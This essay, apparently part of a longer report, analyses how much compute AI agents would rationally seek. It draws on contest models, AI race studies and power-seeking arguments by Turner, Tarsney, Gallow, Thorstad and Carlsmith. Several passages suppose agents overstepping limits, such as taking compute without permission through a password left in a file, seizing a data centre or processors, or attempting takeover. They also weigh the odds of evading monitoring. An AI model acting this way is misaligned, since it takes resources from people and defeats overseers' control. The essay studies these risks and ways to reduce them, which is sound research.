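|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $9,000 | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| 2 | $900 | $5 | $2.50 | 50 cents |
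| 3 | $90 | $5 | $1.25 | 5 cents |
| 4 | $9 | $5 | 63 cents | 0.5 cents |
| 5 | 90 cents | $5 | 31 cents | 0.05 cents |
| 6 | 9 cents | $5 | 16 cents | 0.005 cents |

If each check costs $5, the agent should stop after four. If the cost halves with each check, it should stop after five. If the cost falls tenfold with each check, the agent never has a reason to stop, because the benefit falls at the same rate.

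Bostrom's agent is most unusual in having nothing else to spend its money on, which the dollar figures don't show. Spending five dollars on checking is a cost to an agent with other goals, because it could have bought something else. An agent that wants only 32 paperclips has no use for the money left over after making them, except to do more checking. It doesn't need to value the checks highly to spend money on them, since it values every alternative at zero.

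In *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's later book, one commenter objects that nobody would pay the electricity bill for such an indecisive agent. That is a good reason to expect an agent to stop if it depends on its owner for power, but not if it has its own supply. The post itself suggests that short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil should make long-term investment in infrastructure less attractive.

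A strict deadline would limit how long the agent has reason to keep checking. If it must make the paperclips by midnight, checking after midnight is pointless because it can no longer correct a mistake. The exact wording of the goal also affects how much risk it should accept. If an agent wants its 32 paperclips to go on existing and is 99.9999% sure that they do, further checks can raise its chance of success by at most one in a million. It should not seize a data centre if there is even a one-in-500,000 chance that someone will respond by destroying the paperclips. But if the agent only wants to have made them, their later destruction doesn't affect whether it succeeded. Its main reason for caution is then that someone might shut it down before it finds and corrects a mistake.

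Repeated checks may also stop helping sooner than the table implies. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, every recount will repeat the error. The agent would need a different kind of check, and it might eventually run out of useful ones.

### How the goal changes the stopping point

The next table gives five agents the ceiling curve from before, with stakes of $1 million. They differ only in what they want.

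| Agent | Best amount at $10 a unit | Best amount at $5 a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the best result after costs | 6,300 units | 10,000 units |
| Wants the cheapest way to obtain 80% of the stakes | 2,500 units | 2,500 units |
| Accepts any plan that obtains at least 80% | 2,500 units or more | 2,500 units or more |
| Wants the best result and has no other use for its money | As many as it can afford | As many as it can afford |
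| Wants the best result after costs, and values each unit at $8 for its own sake | 18,400 units | No limit |

The second agent's stopping point doesn't move when compute gets cheaper. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise describes AI agents as minimizing total cost while meeting a minimum standard of quality. The standard has to be achievable, because an agent that insists on 99.9% of the stakes would need 100 million units.

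The third agent looks similar but is much less predictable. It accepts any plan that is good enough, an approach Herbert Simon proposed in 1956. Nothing in such a goal favours a plan that uses few resources over one that uses many. If nine tenths of the acceptable plans involved acquiring a huge amount of compute, an agent that picked among them at random would usually acquire it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, add that one sure way to get a good-enough result is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without restraint. Accepting a good-enough result therefore limits the demand for compute only if the agent also prefers to use fewer resources.

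The last agent in the table wants compute for more than deliberation. An agent that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible needs processors to produce the digits, no matter how well it already plans. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence could also use compute to run simulated lives, if it valued those. If each unit is worth v to the agent apart from any help with its decisions, the effective price falls from p to p − v. At v = $8 and p = $10, the agent buys as if each unit cost $2. When v exceeds p, the agent should keep buying for as long as the price stays at p.

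Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a related result about resources in general. In their model, an agent cares about some regions of the universe but not others. They call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and produces new ones. The agent will always exploit a region it doesn't care about if it can use a cheap lunch to do so and the new resources let it get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could.

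Their example is a universe made of ones and zeros. The agent wants as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can destroy a digit anywhere to get a unit of energy, and use a unit of energy to change a zero to a one. As long as there are enough zeros left to change, every best strategy destroys all, or all but one, of the digits in the region the agent doesn't care about. Each unit of energy adds a one, so the returns don't diminish until the zeros run out.

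The agent in this example does not deliberate, because it already knows the best strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave it to future research to study agents with limited computing ability and their incentive to acquire more. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) is more cautious about resources in general. It notes that even free resources may not improve the best result an agent can obtain, and that a real system may use them badly.

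An agent can also have a goal that uses some other resource directly, such as making as many paperclips as possible out of steel. Its goal doesn't use compute directly, but the more steel it controls, the more it gains from planning well. If its stakes grow in proportion to its resources and k stays at 1%, it should spend about 1.4% of its resources on compute for deliberation, which is $14,400 when it controls $1 million and $14.4 million when it controls $1 billion. Under the ceiling curve, this share halves each time its resources grow eightfold. Such an agent may never stop acquiring compute, but it would use nearly everything else it acquired to make paperclips.

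## How does competition change the amount of compute worth having?

A walker deciding whether to take a coat needs a forecast just accurate enough to settle the choice. Further accuracy is worth nothing, and the weather will be the same whatever the walker does. A chess program playing for a prize has to find better moves than its rival. Whenever the rival buys another computer, the program's chance of winning falls even if it plays as well as before, so it may need more compute to keep the same chance.

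### From chess ratings to a contest formula

The Elo formula makes this exact. Seven (2026), in *Aggregating Elo Ratings*, rewrites it by turning each player's rating into a strength:

*strength = 10^(rating/400)*

*expected score = own strength / (own strength + rival's strength)*

Suppose two copies of a program have C₁ and C₂ units of compute, and each doubling adds e rating points. A copy's rating is then a constant plus e × log₂ C, which makes its strength proportional to a power of C. The constant cancels because both copies share it, and the first copy's expected score is:

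*C₁^m / (C₁^m + C₂^m), with m = e / (400 × log₁₀ 2), or about e/120*

Economists know this as Tullock's contest formula, which Gordon Tullock used in 1980 to model people spending money to try to win a political favour. When m is 1, it works like a lottery in which each unit of compute is one ticket. At 70 Elo per doubling, m is about 0.58, so a program with twice its rival's compute wins 60% of the points instead of the 67% it would win if m were 1. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) calls contests with an exponent below 1 "poor-rewarding" and the rest "rich-rewarding".

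Extra compute improves the odds of winning more in some games than in chess. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) found that Hex programs gained about 500 Elo from ten times the training compute, which is 150 per doubling and gives an m of about 1.25. Jones compares the result to a toy game, identical to Tullock's lottery, in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. In Hex, the gains stopped once a program played perfectly.

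### What two equal rivals spend

Let V be the value of the prize, x the amount that one program spends on compute and y the amount that its rival spends at the same price. The program expects to end up with:

*V × x^m / (x^m + y^m) − x*

It should keep spending until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings. When the two spend equal amounts, another dollar adds mV/(4x), so each stops at:

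*spending = mV/4*

*The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2* (Baye, Kovenock and de Vries, 1994) confirms that this is an equilibrium for any m up to 2, so neither side can do better by changing its own spending alone. With a $1,000 prize and 70 Elo per doubling, each program spends about $145. If one program doubled its spending, it would pay another $145 to raise its expected score from 50% to 60%, which would add $100 to its expected winnings. Halving its spending would save $73 but reduce its expected winnings by $100.

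| Elo per doubling | m | Score with twice the rival's compute | Spending by each of two equal rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.12 | 52% | 2.9% of the prize |
| 70 | 0.58 | 60% | 14.5% |
| 150 | 1.25 | 70% | 31% |
| 240 | 2.0 | 80% | 50% |

The stopping rule for a single agent with logarithmic returns gives almost the same spending, 14.4% of the stakes, when doubling compute adds ten percentage points. But the single agent gets a better result for its money, whereas the two rivals are still level after each spends $145. The rivals' spending grows in proportion to the prize and shrinks as returns get flatter, but it doesn't depend on the price of compute. If the price halves, both buy twice as much and neither gains an advantage.

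A program with cheaper compute wins more points. Suppose one program owns its hardware and pays a third as much per unit of compute as a rival that rents. In equilibrium each still spends about 13% of the prize, but the owner gets three times the compute and wins 65% of the points. If the formula extends to any number of players, total spending rises from 29% of the prize with two equal players to 52% with ten.

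The incentive to acquire compute is strongest when the contest is close. If each doubling of compute adds 70 Elo, an agent with a thousandth of its rival's compute would win about 2% of the points, and either agent would gain less than one percentage point by doubling its compute.

These figures assume that every doubling adds the same number of points, that the players value each dollar equally and that a draw earns half the prize. The first assumption is the weakest for chess, because the gain per doubling shrinks as searches get longer. The race should therefore slow down as the machines get bigger. People also spend somewhat more than the formula predicts. In a laboratory test that Baye and colleagues discuss, players competing for $8 with m set to 1 spent an average of $2.24 each, compared with the predicted $2.

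When the experimenters set m to 3, the formula predicted that each player would spend $6, or $12 in total for an $8 prize, but players spent $3.34. Baye and colleagues showed that the formula doesn't apply when m is 3, because a player could do better by spending nothing. The players should instead randomize how much they spend, and their combined spending then averages no more than the prize. In chess, an m above 2 would require a gain of more than 240 Elo per doubling, which Houdini reached only in its shortest searches.

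### Agreeing to buy less

Since the $145 purchases cancel out, both programs would be better off if they agreed to spend a tenth as much. Each would expect to keep $485.50 instead of $355. But if one kept to $14.50, the other could secretly spend $106, win 76% of the points and keep about $654. If a program caught cheating loses the whole prize, the agreement holds only when the chance of being caught is at least about 23%.

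Computer chess has tried limiting hardware. At the 2008 world championship, one program ran on 40 processor cores and another on 24, according to HIARCS's *16th World Computer Chess Championship*. David Levy then announced in *Times They Are A Changing* that the International Computer Games Association would allow no more than eight cores in 2009, because "one should not be able to buy the title". Some programmers objected that they could no longer show their programs at their best.

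The limit counted cores, so teams could still spend money on faster ones. Four of the top five programs in 2009 used the same fast Intel processor (ICGA's *17th World Computer Chess Championship*). ChessBase complained in *Rybka wins 17th World Computer Chess Championship* that the rule shut out clusters of ordinary parts and favoured expensive workstations. After surveying the programmers, the organizers dropped the limit for 2010 and added a separate championship on identical borrowed machines (ICGA's *Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship* (2010)). The first prize in the unrestricted event was €1,000. By the formula, that would justify spending only €145 in a contest between two equals. Teams with large clusters presumably wanted the title or the sales it might bring, and some could borrow their hardware.

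AI companies face a similar problem, and a race between them could also cause a disaster for everyone. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

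In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms advance a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops knows its rival will follow. If each learns of the other's stopping only after a long enough delay, it becomes an equilibrium for both to race until disaster, since the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. When the firms only partly trust each other, better monitoring can do harm at first, because each is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped.

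*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for research, rather than how much to buy, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. Gan set the strength of that effect so that the companies would put half their compute into research. They then take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If arriving early improves the odds half as much, the research share falls to 8% and the period lengthens to 29 months. A rule that binds all three companies, chosen to maximize their joint payoff, lengthens the period to 69 months.

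The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. As in the chess formula, a flatter contest leads to a slower race. One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals only partly match its slowdown. Gan therefore expects little effect on speed from the accord that six AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026, which provides for safety audits but sets no speed limit.

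### Can a small advantage decide a contest?

The writer Ramez Naam has argued that AI will bring only modest changes, because extra computing yields small returns on hard problems. The essayist Gwern Branwen replies in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that a small advantage on a task can have large consequences, especially in competition. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and a shipping company whose profit is only a few percent of revenue gains a great deal by removing the last 1–2% of waste from its routes.

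Branwen also argues that advantages add up over repeated games. The chess program Komodo, rated 3358, should score about 94% in a game against Magnus Carlsen at his peak rating of 2882, and its chance of winning a five-game match is about 99.8%. The arithmetic is right if there are no draws, but 476 points is already a large advantage. At 70 Elo per doubling, a program would need more than 100 times the compute to gain that many points.

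A program with twice its opponent's compute wins 60% of games. Without draws, it wins an 11-game match 75% of the time and a 101-game match 98% of the time. The same advantage is therefore worth much more in a long match, which gives rivals a reason to spend more on compute. Two equal rivals should each spend about 39% of the prize's value if an 11-game match decides the winner, compared with 14.5% for a single game. In the extreme case, the larger investment always wins, so one extra unit of compute could be worth the whole prize. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) contrasts such contests with Tullock's rule, under which the chance of winning rises gradually with investment.

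Many contests are less sensitive than this. Draws reduce the advantage of extra compute, as they do between the best chess programs. The 2010 championship rules needed a way to settle a play-off that stayed level. In the last game, White had 12 minutes and Black had 10, and a draw counted as a win for Black.

Luck has a similar effect. *Ludometrics* (2018) explains that we can read an Elo-type formula as a model in which each player's performance varies randomly around its skill and the better performance wins. If more luck doubles the spread of performances, m halves, and so does the amount equal rivals should spend. *Ludometrics* describes the variation as fresh in each game, which is why a long match can average it out, but a contest that happens only once cannot.

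An early lead may not last, either. *Tullock Brings Perseverance and Suspense to Tug-of-War* models a contest made up of many battles, each decided by Tullock's formula. A player that has fallen behind keeps trying and sometimes wins, so the lead often changes hands. The paper contrasts this with a version in which whoever spends more on a battle wins it, and players give up before the end.

Factors other than compute can decide the result. Rybka, which ran on 40 cores in 2008, finished first again under the eight-core limit with 8 points out of 9, though the organizers later disqualified it. Its better score on nearly equal hardware suggests that its software mattered more than its extra cores. One critic of the limit pointed out that Zappa had failed to win the 2006 championship with 512 processors.

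### A lead that ends the contest

In Bostrom's case of the first superintelligence, the prize is control of the future, and a rival may have no later chance to catch up. Under the contest formula with an m of 0.58, two equal rivals should each spend everything they own once the prize is worth more than about seven times their individual resources. An agent with large ambitions could easily value control of the future that highly. Even at 14 Elo per doubling, a prize worth 35 times each rival's resources would be enough.

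This conclusion depends on the lead being decisive. In Gan's model, a company one year ahead of two evenly matched rivals wins the prize only 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time when all three are evenly matched. Gan chose the formula and fitted its sensitivity, so the 55% isn't a measurement, but it shows that a long head start need not make a win nearly certain.

Rivals may also combine against the leader. In a parable by Branwen, a worm raises this objection, confident that the worms would smell a superior creature coming and "wriggle together in a big ball to crush it". Builders then pave over the worms' compost heap. The parable assumes that the worms have no way to stop a steamroller, but companies or governments that are only slightly behind may have a way to stop the leader.

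How much an alliance helps depends on m. Suppose a leader has twice as much compute as each of two rivals. If the rivals pool their compute, they match the leader and have a 50% chance of winning. If they compete separately, the chance that one of them wins is 46% at an m of 1.25, so the alliance helps them. At an m of 0.58 it is 57%, so the alliance hurts them. Rivals that control something the leader needs, such as its supply of chips, can do more damage by withholding it than by pooling their compute.

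Bostrom accepts that competition between agents of similar power complicates the argument in ways that nobody fully understands. He gives the example of an agent that starts after others have secured all the resources within reach, so more compute would not help it expand.

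## How strong an incentive do the arguments about AI establish?

Writers on AI risk usually treat compute as one form of power, alongside money, energy and influence over people. When they say that AI systems would seek it, they may mean any of four claims, each of which needs its own support.

| Claim | What it needs besides a positive marginal return |
|---|---|
| More compute would help with most goals | Nothing, as long as the agent gets the compute free |
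| Agents with most goals would therefore seek some | A way of getting it that costs less than it adds, and an agent that notices it |
| They would seek it at serious cost to others | Goals that give little weight to the harm, and little fear of being stopped |
| They would seek it without limit | A cost that keeps falling at least as fast as the benefit |

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws a similar distinction between power serving an agent's goals, the agent pursuing power, and the agent pursuing it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad could use more money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter to him. Omohundro's chess robot would rob the bank, since its only goal is to win at chess. Money would be useful to both,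 so its usefulness can't explain why only the robot would steal.

Seeking compute without limit is also different from seeking it harmfully. One agent might keep buying processors forever, while another might cripple a hospital's computers to use them for one night.

### Does more compute help with most goals?

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney argues mathematically that power helps with most goals. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of probabilities it can give to different outcomes, and draws the agent's preferences at random, without favouring any outcome in advance. If an upgrade widens that range in every direction, every agent that cares at all which outcome occurs will prefer to have it.

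Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent can aim at any one of them and get it 60% of the time, with a 20% chance of each of the others. A faster computer raises the 60% to 70% and lowers each 20% to 15%. Whatever the agent wants, the computer is worth between 5% and 10% of its stakes, meaning the difference in value between its best and worst outcomes. Agents with different goals would therefore all find the computer useful and accept some risk to get it, but one with tiny stakes would give up almost nothing else for it. An agent that values the three outcomes at 1, ½ and 0 would accept up to about a 9.7% risk that trying to get the computer guarantees the worst outcome.

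Tarsney calls the application to money, energy and compute more tenuous, because real resources do not help with every end. Real choices also usually involve giving something up. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that extra options cannot lower the best achievable result if the old options stay as good, but that acquiring resources can take time or provoke other people, which makes the old options worse.

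Once there is a trade-off, the agent's goals matter again. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and an agent can choose one of two devices. The first rules out one outcome of the agent's choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second makes one outcome of the agent's choice three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that would be happy with nine of the ten outcomes should take the first device, which guarantees success, while the second gives it a 92% chance. An agent that would be happy with only one outcome should take the second, which gives it a 25% chance instead of 11%. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. An agent choosing between buying processors and hiring guards could easily face this kind of trade-off.

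The prediction is much stronger for an agent that could get near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would have reason to seek it, unless the agent's prospects were already very good or the attempt would have serious downsides. Tarsney expects the argument to be much less informative about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can get such power and seeking it is risky.

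### What would an agent with random desires do?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects to the inference that an agent will seek something because it would be useful to have. Being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve many things, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth to him. An AI that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to improve its own mind first, because that would delay the milk.

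Gallow asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were random. Each complete way the world could go, including what the agent does, gets an independent value, so the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two actions. When it has more than two options, it slightly favours actions that leave less to chance. It also tends to preserve its current desires and to favour actions that allow more choices later. If it can take a prize today or wait for any of nine others, it will wait 90% of the time, because today's prize has only a one-in-ten chance of being its favourite.

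Gallow finds no such bias towards acquiring resources or improving the agent's own thinking. If anything, a smarter agent may be less able to predict its own later choices, which leaves more to chance. An agent that prefers to have more choices won't always prefer safety, since it will tend to play Russian roulette if only those who play and survive get to choose again.

Whether an agent takes a faster computer that raises its reliability from 60% to 70% depends heavily on how its desires are drawn. In Tarsney's model, every agent that prefers some outcomes to others takes the computer if it is free. In Gallow's model, the agent has six plans, because it can aim at any of three outcomes with or without the computer, and it values the same outcome differently under each plan. If those values follow a bell curve, the agent takes the computer only about 53% of the time.

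Tarsney's assumption fits an agent that cares only about the result. A chess program whose goal is to win should value a win on two computers about as much as a win on one. Gallow's assumption allows for agents that also care about their methods, as developers often want them to, but it makes an aversion to using a second computer as likely as a liking for it. Both assumptions draw an agent's goals at random, whereas developers choose and train them. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about, so the near-even odds in Gallow's model are not very reassuring.

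### Agents that settle for a good-enough result

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in many environments, the best plan under most reward functions is one that keeps options open. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, extended the argument to agents that don't choose the best plan, including ones that accept any good-enough result. The extended argument requires only that the agent be retargetable, which roughly means that changing its goal can redirect it from one outcome to another.

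For example, suppose an agent can reach one result with its present computer and nine others only by getting a second computer. The ten results are worth 1 to 10 points, in random order. One version of the agent takes the best result after costs, and the other picks at random among results worth at least 6 points after costs.

| Cost of the second computer | Chance that the agent seeking the best result gets it | Chance that the agent seeking a good-enough result gets it |
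|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 90% | 90% |
| 1.5 points | 80% | 85% |
| 3.5 points | 60% | 70% |
| 9.5 points | 0% | 0% |

When the second computer is free, both agents get it 90% of the time, because nine of the ten possible results require it. When it costs something, the agent that accepts a good-enough result is more likely to get it than the other agent, because that agent doesn't prefer the cheaper of two acceptable plans. If an agent's search finds the one result that doesn't need the computer but only one of the nine that do, its chance of getting a free computer falls to 50%.

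Thorstad objects to counting options in this way. In Turner's earlier model, shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, so it offers few options. Thorstad imagines replacing shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent can count sheep forever. The theorem then implies that agents tend to go to Dreamland. But if a sophisticated agent would treat those states as much the same, their number is a poor guide to what it would do. Similarly, a data centre that can run a trillion nearly identical calculations doesn't give an agent a trillion separate reasons to want it.

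Thorstad also objects that training does not choose goals by shuffling values among outcomes. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street and hates the idea of robbing her could not easily have had the opposite values. The theorem establishes a tendency across possible goals, so it predicts how real systems will behave only to the extent that their goals resemble a random selection.

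### What the models leave out

| Model | Cost of acquiring resources | Limit on the agent's computation | Effect of adding the missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benson-Tilsen and Soares | Counts the resources used | None | The agent may overlook profitable resources or leave them alone because of risk |
| Turner and Tadepalli | Enters only through the value of each result | Allows imperfect choices but doesn't charge for thinking | The tendency weakens as costs rise or the search finds fewer plans |
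| Tarsney | Allows costs and risks but leaves their size for later work | None | More choices become trade-offs that depend on the agent's goals |
| Gallow | Enters as one more thing the agent may like or dislike | None, though Gallow mentions the cost of deliberating over more options | Thinking becomes useful, but a longer list of options can be a burden |

None of these models includes an agent whose deliberation uses up its resources. In most of them the agent already knows its best plan, so compute could only help it carry the plan out, for example by calculating digits of pi. Tarsney comes closest to the bounded agent's problem by treating the ability to learn more from existing evidence as free information, which never hurts a perfectly rational agent.

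If these models limited the agent's computation, the agent would have a reason to want compute that the models now leave out, because more compute would improve its choices. But the limit might also keep the agent from thinking of a good way to get more, or working one out might take longer than the extra compute would save.

### When would the agent harm others to get it?

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also prove a result about agents that do care about the regions they take resources from. Suppose a region's best state is worth only 5 points more to an agent than its worst state. If taking resources from that region would let the agent gain 8 points elsewhere, every best plan takes some of them.

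Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that taking some resources is an ordinary trade-off. Catastrophe would require the agent to take enough to disempower everyone and still judge the exchange worthwhile. The agent's designers also set the weight on each region in the model. If they give the human region a large weight, the agent has reason to move resources into it.

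Benson-Tilsen and Soares partly answer this. In their model universe of ones and zeros, an agent that cares about a region still rearranges it to suit its own goal, which the inhabitants may not share. Giving the region a large weight in that goal protects the inhabitants only if the agent values what they value. The main dispute is over how likely designers are to get the agent's values badly wrong.

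Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned without being dangerous. Simple programs have learned odd goals, such as collecting keys instead of opening chests, but Thorstad argues that language models understand human instructions far too well for these cases to be a good guide to how they behave. When GPT-4o was asked to imagine itself as a superintelligence seeking a cure for cancer, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. Its answer to this hypothetical question is evidence that it recognizes the harm, but only weak evidence of what an agent will do during a long task when breaking a rule would help it succeed.

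Seeking compute also harms other people only to the extent that they lose something. Tarsney describes friends ordering pizza who would each go along with any toppings another suggested. Each friend has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. An agent that finds a faster algorithm likewise takes nothing from anyone, but one that takes over a university's processors leaves its researchers with less compute.

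### Three agents compared

In an essay on when AI systems would seek power, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an agent's best forbidden option with its best permitted one. The comparison depends on how good the permitted option is, how much the agent wants what it would gain from the forbidden one, how much it dislikes the steps needed to get it, and how bad failure would be. For example, an employee who could steal $10 million also has to consider whether she likes her job, whether she minds lying, what life on the run would be like, and what would happen if the police caught her. The result of the comparison differs greatly between three kinds of agent.

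A coding agent with ten minutes to fix a bug may use more of its permitted compute if its first attempt fails. Carlsmith notes that it might not have time to hack into more, however useful that would be. If permitted compute is cheap, the agent also loses most of its reason to try, because stolen processors would add little to what it can already use. But a short deadline gives little protection if the agent can get more compute in seconds, such as by using a password left in a file, especially if its own allowance is too small for the task.

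A research agent told to discover as much as it can about a disease over several years has good reason to keep asking for more compute, because each discovery raises new questions and hardware bought this year can help with next year's work. But it also needs laboratories, patients' data and the trust of the people who control them, so compute may not be what limits its progress, and getting caught stealing it could end the project. The agent will probably want more compute whenever the price is low enough, but whether it would harm people to get it depends on what it values besides discoveries and on how well its owners can monitor it.

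The strength of the incentive depends heavily on how the goal is worded. Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers, might turn the Earth into computers. An agent that wanted only the proof could stop once it had found and checked one, but an agent told to discover as much as possible would have no such end point.

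All four claims are most plausible for an agent with an unbounded goal and a real chance of a decisive lead. If it controlled the world's resources, it could build almost any amount of compute, and nobody would be left to stop it. Carlsmith argues that if takeover is very easy and can happen in many ways, even a slight preference for the result is enough reason for the agent to attempt it, because it has little reason to fear failure and can choose another method if it dislikes one.

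The conclusion weakens quickly when success is uncertain. An agent that already expects to get most of what it wants, and would lose it all by failing, should attempt a takeover only if it is nearly certain to succeed.

### Are weak incentives harmless?

Even if compute has steeply diminishing returns, an agent with a lot of it can still have an incentive to take other people's resources, because the gain, though small, can be greater than what it loses by taking them.

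Suppose each doubling of compute adds 1% of the stakes, and an agent could increase its compute by one millionth by taking over all the land that people use. The gain would be about 14 billionths of the stakes, or about $14,400 if the stakes are worth $1 trillion. An agent that cares only about the stakes should take the land if doing so costs less than that. Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue similarly that an agent with far more energy elsewhere would still take the roughly 10 million joules of sunlight that each square metre of land receives a day, unless the trouble outweighed the gain.

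A weak incentive is easy to outweigh. In the example, an aversion to displacing people would be enough if the agent valued avoiding it at more than $14,400, which is tiny compared with a trillion dollars. It is difficult to make the aversion apply to every way of getting the resources. If an agent has ten ways to get extra compute, and its training has a 99% chance of ruling out each one, there is about a 10% chance that at least one remains open. With 500 ways, the chance is over 99%.

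This calculation treats each of the 500 ways as a separate problem for training. A person who refuses to steal does not need to be taught about each kind of lock, and Thorstad's view of language models suggests that they may generalize in the same way. If they do, one well-learned principle could cover all 500, but a flaw in that principle could leave many of them open at once.

### What can designers change?

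Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do and what would happen if it tried. People use both to prevent crime when they teach children that it is wrong and make it hard to get away with. Designers can likewise change an agent's costs, permissions and stakes as well as its goals.

Suppose extra compute is worth $100 to an agent. If the agent tries to take it without permission, it succeeds 90% of the time. Otherwise the owner catches it and withdraws access worth $500. Trying has an expected value of $40 (0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $500), so an agent with no scruples should do it.

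Now suppose the owner lets the agent ask for more compute, grants 80% of requests and doesn't penalize it for asking. The agent should ask first. But if the owner refuses, taking the compute is still worth $40, so permission to ask prevents only four fifths of the thefts. If better monitoring then raises the chance of being caught to 20%, taking the compute has an expected value of −$20, and the agent should accept the refusal even though its goals haven't changed.

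Designers can also weaken the incentive by giving agents smaller tasks. An agent that receives one experiment at a time, with a fixed budget and a clear end, has less use for a data centre than one told to advance a whole field. Carlsmith thinks much of the work people want from AI fits into fairly short tasks, although some of it, such as helping a company grow for five years, does not. Penalizing an agent for the compute it uses gives it a reason to economize, as it did for the Atari programs, but only if the agent can't avoid the penalty by using unmetered compute.

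Thorstad suggests giving the agent goals that include risk aversion, limits on how much it can value any result, and rules it may not break for any benefit. Another proposal is to have the agent estimate the probability that people would consider an action acceptable, and multiply the action's value by the square of that probability. An action worth 1,000 points with a 10% chance of being acceptable would count for only 10. But a million-point action with the same chance would still count for 10,000, so an agent with very high stakes also needs Thorstad's stricter version, which excludes any action whose probability falls below a set threshold. Either version works only if the agent's estimates are honest and accurate.

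Controls on an agent's options work best while people can still detect and punish what it does. They would do little to restrain an agent that could defeat its owners easily and in many ways, so safety would depend almost entirely on its goals. Carlsmith therefore recommends trying not to create an AI with such an advantage.
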